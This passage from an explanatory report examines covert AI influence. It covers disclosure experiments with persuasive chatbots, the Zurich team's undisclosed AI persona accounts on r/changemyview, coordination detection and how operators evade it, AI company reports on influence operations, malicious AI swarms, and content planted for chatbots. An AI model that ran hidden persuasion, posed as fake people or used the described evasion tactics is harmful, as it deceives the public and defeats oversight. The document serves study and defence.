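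Visibility probably explains part of the contrast. Smith and colleagues' notice interrupted the conversation and came with a tutorial, while many people overlooked the small link in the advertising study. The stakes differ too. A shopper who sees that a book is sponsored can reasonably buy it anyway, since it may still be good, but few people would knowingly follow advice designed to harm them.

Disclosure therefore makes an influence open only for people who take the information in, and the influence may continue even then. The writing assistant is an awkward case for the disclosure test because most users were unaware of its influence, yet telling them about it made no detectable difference. On this evidence, its influence would not count as covert. A regulator concerned about such assistants would have to restrict their slant, because a notice would probably achieve little.

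Late disclosure seems less effective than early disclosure. When Smith and colleagues eventually told everyone about the chatbot's hidden aim, participants who had talked to it without tags lowered their opinion of its advice. But they still rated the advice more accurate, and were more willing to act on it, than participants who had seen tags. The researchers also cite work showing that disclosure can backfire, for instance by making people feel pressure to follow advice they distrust.

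Sellers may not mind a duty to disclose, since labelling reduced sales less than concealment did. In the bookshop, the chatbot sold sponsored books to 61% of shoppers when it pushed them without a label, 55% with the label and warning, and 41% when it had to hide its intent. A law that required only a label might therefore lead companies to promote products openly and more forcefully, with little benefit to shoppers. Regulators should test whether people notice a label and choose differently, because displaying one doesn't guarantee either.

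### Whether warnings damage trust in honest answers

Participants in Orchinik and Rand's experiments trusted generative AI about 0.8 points less on a 100-point scale after reading a warning, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, but a general question about trust is a poor guide to whether someone will believe a particular accurate answer, and every participant had talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Smith and colleagues' study had no group with an honest chatbot either.

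There is some evidence that suspicion of an AI can protect false beliefs as well as true ones. DiGiuseppe and Robison had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, which ChatGPT tried to correct. The correction was less effective when a short message told participants that the model was biased against their party. The message was more of a political attack than a neutral lesson, so the result may not apply to milder warnings.

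A better experiment would give some people a slanted assistant and others an accurate one, and warn half of each group:

gain in discernment = reduction in the effect of slanted answers − reduction in the effect of accurate answers

If a warning halves the effect of both slanted and accurate answers, people have become more sceptical without getting better at telling the two apart. A general warning on every study assistant could therefore make people discount the honest ones too. A specific notice, such as "This assistant favours the case against rent control", would appear only where an audit had found a slant. Orchinik and Rand always showed the general warning alongside the specific one, so we can't tell from their experiments how well a specific notice would work alone.

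## Detecting hidden AI influence across platforms

People can issue a notice about a slanted assistant only if they know which assistant is slanted. Suppose instead that thirty new members join the town's online forum before the rent control vote. Some pose as worried tenants and others as struggling landlords, but one person runs them all with a language model. Residents don't know that an AI is writing the posts or who runs the accounts. An investigator has only traces to work from, such as what the accounts posted, when they posted it and who saw it, because there is no product to test and no company to ask for a system prompt.

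### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich ran accounts like these on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with over 3.8 million members where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The experiment lasted from November 2024 to March 2025, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments.

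The accounts used invented lives to support their arguments. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that one posed as a rape victim, one as a trauma counsellor and one as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* explains that the researchers also tailored replies to people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which one language model guessed from their earlier posts. The researchers checked every comment for harmful content before posting it.

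The experiment became public in April 2025 because the researchers told the moderators about it as "part of a disclosure step" (Ho, 2025). Reddit hadn't known about it either, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

Reddit's automated spam filters did somewhat better than its people at catching the researchers' accounts. They eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34, which means that Reddit hid their posts without telling the account holder (404 Media, *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*). Heise's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* gives the total as 13, probably because it counts only the accounts that were not banned. There is no sign that the filters identified the text as AI-written or linked the accounts to one operator.

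A well-moderated forum, whose members are practised at picking arguments apart, apparently missed the AI accounts for four months. The accounts were hard to spot because they averaged only about 50 comments each and nobody can check a life story on a pseudonymous forum. But this is a single case, and some members may have had suspicions they never reported.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The university's ethics commission formally warned the lead researcher, but called the risks minimal and said that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The university later told 404 Media that the results would not be published. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the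 worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University said that it had harmed the forum, because members might no longer trust that they were arguing with people.

The critics have the better case. Participants in the laboratory experiments were also misled, but they had agreed to take part in research, whereas the forum's members had not. Some members may have confided in an AI account posing as a rape victim. The moderators had helped more than a dozen research teams before, and the Zurich team could have asked them for permission without alerting the members. If the moderators had refused, the researchers could have tested their model on an archive of the forum, as OpenAI had done. An archive can't show whether a live community notices AI accounts, but that limitation doesn't justify experimenting on people without their consent.

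### Signs of coordination among accounts

A single account reveals little, so investigators compare accounts with each other. They assume that real people differ in what they share and when, as *Beyond Disinformation* explains, so a group of accounts that behave alike may have one operator (*Beyond Disinformation* (2026) reviews the methods). The analysis usually goes like this:

1. **List each account's actions,** such as the links it shared, the hashtags it used and the times at which it posted.
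2. **Give rare actions more weight,** since two people who share a popular link have little in common. A usual formula is:

   weight = log(number of accounts ÷ number of accounts that took the action)

Links shared by fewer accounts get more weight. Among 10,000 accounts, a newspaper article shared by 5,000 gets a weight of 0.7, and an obscure blog post shared by ten gets 6.9. Investigators then score every pair of accounts for similarity and connect the pairs that score above a threshold. They examine the connected groups by hand, looking at when the accounts were created and whether they have real followers.

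Groups of similar accounts are stronger evidence than similar pairs, because among so many pairs some will look alike by chance. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so even if only one unrelated pair in a million looked alike, the analysis would wrongly link about 50 pairs.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a recent successful detection on X. One set of accounts had been posting political cartoons about US tariffs, and another had been falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. Within a few hours, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated user. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. X appears to have suspended them independently.

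More careful operators can avoid these signs. Older botnets posted the same text repeatedly, but a language model can word the same point differently in each post. *TeleTwin* (2026) reports that bot detectors trained on older data lost accuracy on a simulated botnet run by language models. Software that tries to recognise machine-written text is no substitute, because it is unreliable on short posts in several languages. Operators also vary the intervals between posts and imitate the language of real communities, according to *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026).

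The method can also wrongly flag real people. If a tenants' union asks 200 members to share a link on Monday evening, they will look much like a botnet. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that not all coordination is manipulation. Published accuracy figures may not reflect this problem, because standard tests compare bots with randomly chosen users. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends comparing bots with real people who post as often, and testing detectors on later events and different platforms from those in their training data.

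### Test accounts and donated data

Coordination analysis covers what accounts post but not what a platform shows to whom. To study that, researchers can set up test accounts with chosen ages and interests and use software to scroll through each feed and record every post shown. Comparing the feeds of two accounts that differ in only one respect is like comparing a chatbot's answers to matched questions in an audit.

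Test accounts work best for content that a platform shows to many people. They are poor at detecting influence aimed at particular individuals because they have no friends or posting history. The Zurich replies, for example, drew on people's earlier posts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more extreme case, an operation that the company linked to an Iranian opposition group. The operators copied an activist's Telegram account, had Claude imitate his style from about 8,400 of his posts, and used the imitation to hold political conversations with his contacts, who would not have included a researcher's test account.

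The contacts could have shown researchers those messages. People can donate their data by requesting a copy from a platform and giving it to researchers, or by installing a browser extension that records what they see. Thousands of people installed such an extension for Stray and colleagues' ranking experiment. But volunteers may differ from other users, and browser extensions can't record what happens in phone apps.

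Small samples can also miss an operation entirely. If an operation reaches one user in a thousand, there is a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) that none of 500 randomly chosen donors has seen it. Exposure can be very uneven. During Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and a random sample of 500 donors would include only about five of those users.

### What AI companies find in their own logs

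The company that provides the model can see an operation before any of its content reaches a platform. Operators often reveal a lot to their chatbot. Those described in OpenAI's June report asked ChatGPT to polish work reports on how to build credible accounts and avoid detection on Facebook. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a supposed Latin American research institute as a Russian front, partly because operators had used ChatGPT to write about wages and hiring there (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

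OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One to Six and measures how far an operation has spread beyond its own accounts. The table shows seven operations they reported between June and October 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is the source for the International Burke Institute.

| Operation | What the operators did | Category | Evidence of reach |
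|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan politics (Anthropic) | Generated posts in batches of exactly 50 | One | None among real people |
| US tariffs and technology (OpenAI) | Posted short comments and cartoons on X | One | Little or no engagement |
| Iranian opposition (Anthropic) | Impersonated an activist and created AI-generated spokespeople | Two | Anthropic couldn't confirm any |
| Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan (Anthropic) | Ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organisation | Three | Anthropic couldn't confirm broad attention or policy impact |
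| International Burke Institute (OpenAI) | Promoted a think tank whose website consisted largely of copied articles | Low Three | Few views of posts, but Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers |
| Invented journalists, Iran (OpenAI) | Placed articles under at least seven false names | Four | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, often with few reactions |
| Social Research Center, Russia (OpenAI) | Ran a false research institute and spread fake audio clips | Five | Fact-checks and official denials |

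The two operations with the widest reach depended heavily on real people, while those that mass-produced posts got almost no attention. In one, editors published the invented journalists' articles. In the other, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Social Research Center hired local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians and who wrote much of its published research themselves.

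Even a rating of Five is weak evidence of persuasion. In May 2026, the Russian operators released a fake recording in which an employee of Bolivia's state water company said the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government issued a denial, which suggests officials thought the claim was spreading but doesn't show how many people believed it.

The main weakness of this method is that each company sees only how its own models are used. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use several models for different parts of their work. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that Anthropic has seen banned users move to open-source models. Operators can run those on private computers without leaving logs at any AI company. Sharing information helps; for example, Anthropic found the Kenyan operation through a tip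 from OpenAI. But outsiders can't check the companies' findings against the logs, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

### The warning about AI swarms

Future operations may depend less on people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which appeared in the journal Science in 2026, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

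- keep persistent identities and memories;
- pursue shared aims while varying their tone and content;
- adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond;
- need little human oversight;
- can work across several platforms.

Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a majority view by having its agents pose as unconnected people who agree with each other and like each other's posts. People are often influenced by what others seem to think, so the swarm might change opinions even if no single account is persuasive. It could also test many versions of a message, keep the ones that work, and harass critics until they withdraw from public life.

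The Iranian opposition network already met part of the definition. Its agents had long-term memory files and produced content for several platforms without a person directing each session. However, a committee still approved the work, which is more human oversight than the definition allows.

There are good reasons to doubt that swarms would have large effects. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research that found no detectable effect of the 2016 Russian campaign on opinions or turnout. They reply that reliance on human labour limited that campaign and that it also aimed to spread distrust. But cheap labour doesn't guarantee attention, as the Kenyan and Chinese operations showed. Platforms also have some reason to act against swarms, because users may leave if they think they are talking to machines.

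On the other hand, the companies' reports can't include operations that nobody has found, and the Zurich accounts came to light only because their operators confessed. Experiments with a single chatbot also don't test the effect of a false majority. The warning is therefore a plausible description of what AI agents could do, but there is little evidence yet of how many minds they would change. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and don't predict that they will happen.

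One proposal is for platforms to monitor continuously for unusual coordination, with public audits, and for researchers to test detectors on simulated swarms. *TeleTwin* provides such a simulation for Telegram. Another proposal is to let people prove that they are human while posting anonymously. This would make fake accounts harder to create, but operators could hijack verified ones, and a badly designed scheme could expose dissidents who depend on anonymity.

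### Material planted for chatbots to repeat

An operator can also write for machines instead of people. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and have few human visitors, so their main audience is probably the software that collects text for language models.

This is good evidence that someone tried to influence chatbots, but weak evidence that they succeeded. A planted page has to pass the developer's filters, and its effect may then be outweighed by the rest of the training data on the subject. Planted claims are most likely to work on obscure subjects, where few other pages contradict them. The two October operations may have had a better way to influence chatbots' answers, whether or not they intended to, because a chatbot with web search could treat an article in a genuine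 news outlet as a reliable source. OpenAI's rating measures their reach among people, so it doesn't show whether any chatbot repeated their claims.

A tester can look for planted material by choosing a false detail that appears only on the suspected sites. Suppose 200 new websites say that rent control in a neighbouring town cut building by 43%, and no official figure supports this. The tester asks several chatbots about the neighbouring town, with web search switched on and then off:

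- If the 43% appears only with search on, the chatbot probably found it on the web. Its links may show where, and the company can exclude those sites immediately.
- If it also appears with search off, the claim may have entered the model in training. Excluding the sites from search won't remove it.

The tester should also ask about made-up figures that have never been published, because some chatbots agree with almost anything a question suggests. Even a clear result would show only that the material reached the chatbot. To find out who planted it, the investigator has to return to coordination analysis, comparing the websites' owners, publication times and shared text. The Pravda network's duplicates make this fairly easy, but an operator could make it harder by having a language model rewrite each copy.

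### Who can get the data

Outsiders can see public posts, but only the platform can see which accounts share a device or an internet address. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a national authority can request data, including non-public data, to study risks to society such as effects on elections. Article 40(12) gives other qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, access to data that is public on the service.

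Experience with these rights is still limited. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether Google's AI-written search summaries draw readers away from news sites. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a report on a September keynote by the researcher Katrin Weller, describes the access as helpful but "not a perfect solution". Platforms may also resist. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing researchers' access to public data.

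The Commission extended these rules to a chatbot on 31 August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It designated Reddit on the same day, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). Stanciuc gives the end of November as the compliance deadline, but Vermeulen and Lemoine say the duties start in January 2027. The January date fits the four months mentioned in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf* (Mast, 2026).

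It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations don't involve search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that ordinary chat may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The study assistant probably falls outside these rules, because few school products reach 45 million users.

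Access to public data is also much less useful for studying a chatbot than a forum, because almost every conversation with ChatGPT is private, while anyone can read r/changemyview. Researchers could still ask ChatGPT their own questions, but they would need vetted access or donated conversations to study the answers it gives other people.

Those conversations can contain medical problems, family quarrels and political opinions. Removing names only partly protects people, since the Zurich team's model could guess users' age, ethnicity and politics from their posts alone. The details that best reveal a hidden operator, such as shared devices and login times, can also identify innocent users. Article 40 therefore requires applicants for vetted access to disclose their funding, show that they can protect personal data and request only what their research needs. A university affiliation alone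 would be a poor safeguard, since university researchers ran the Reddit experiment.

Researchers can partly solve this problem by running their analysis on the company's computers and taking away only statistics, much as Sharma and colleagues did with Claude conversations. This protects users better than handing over transcripts, though small groups can still be identifiable. But the company also learns what the researchers are looking for, which is a serious drawback if they suspect it of steering its users.
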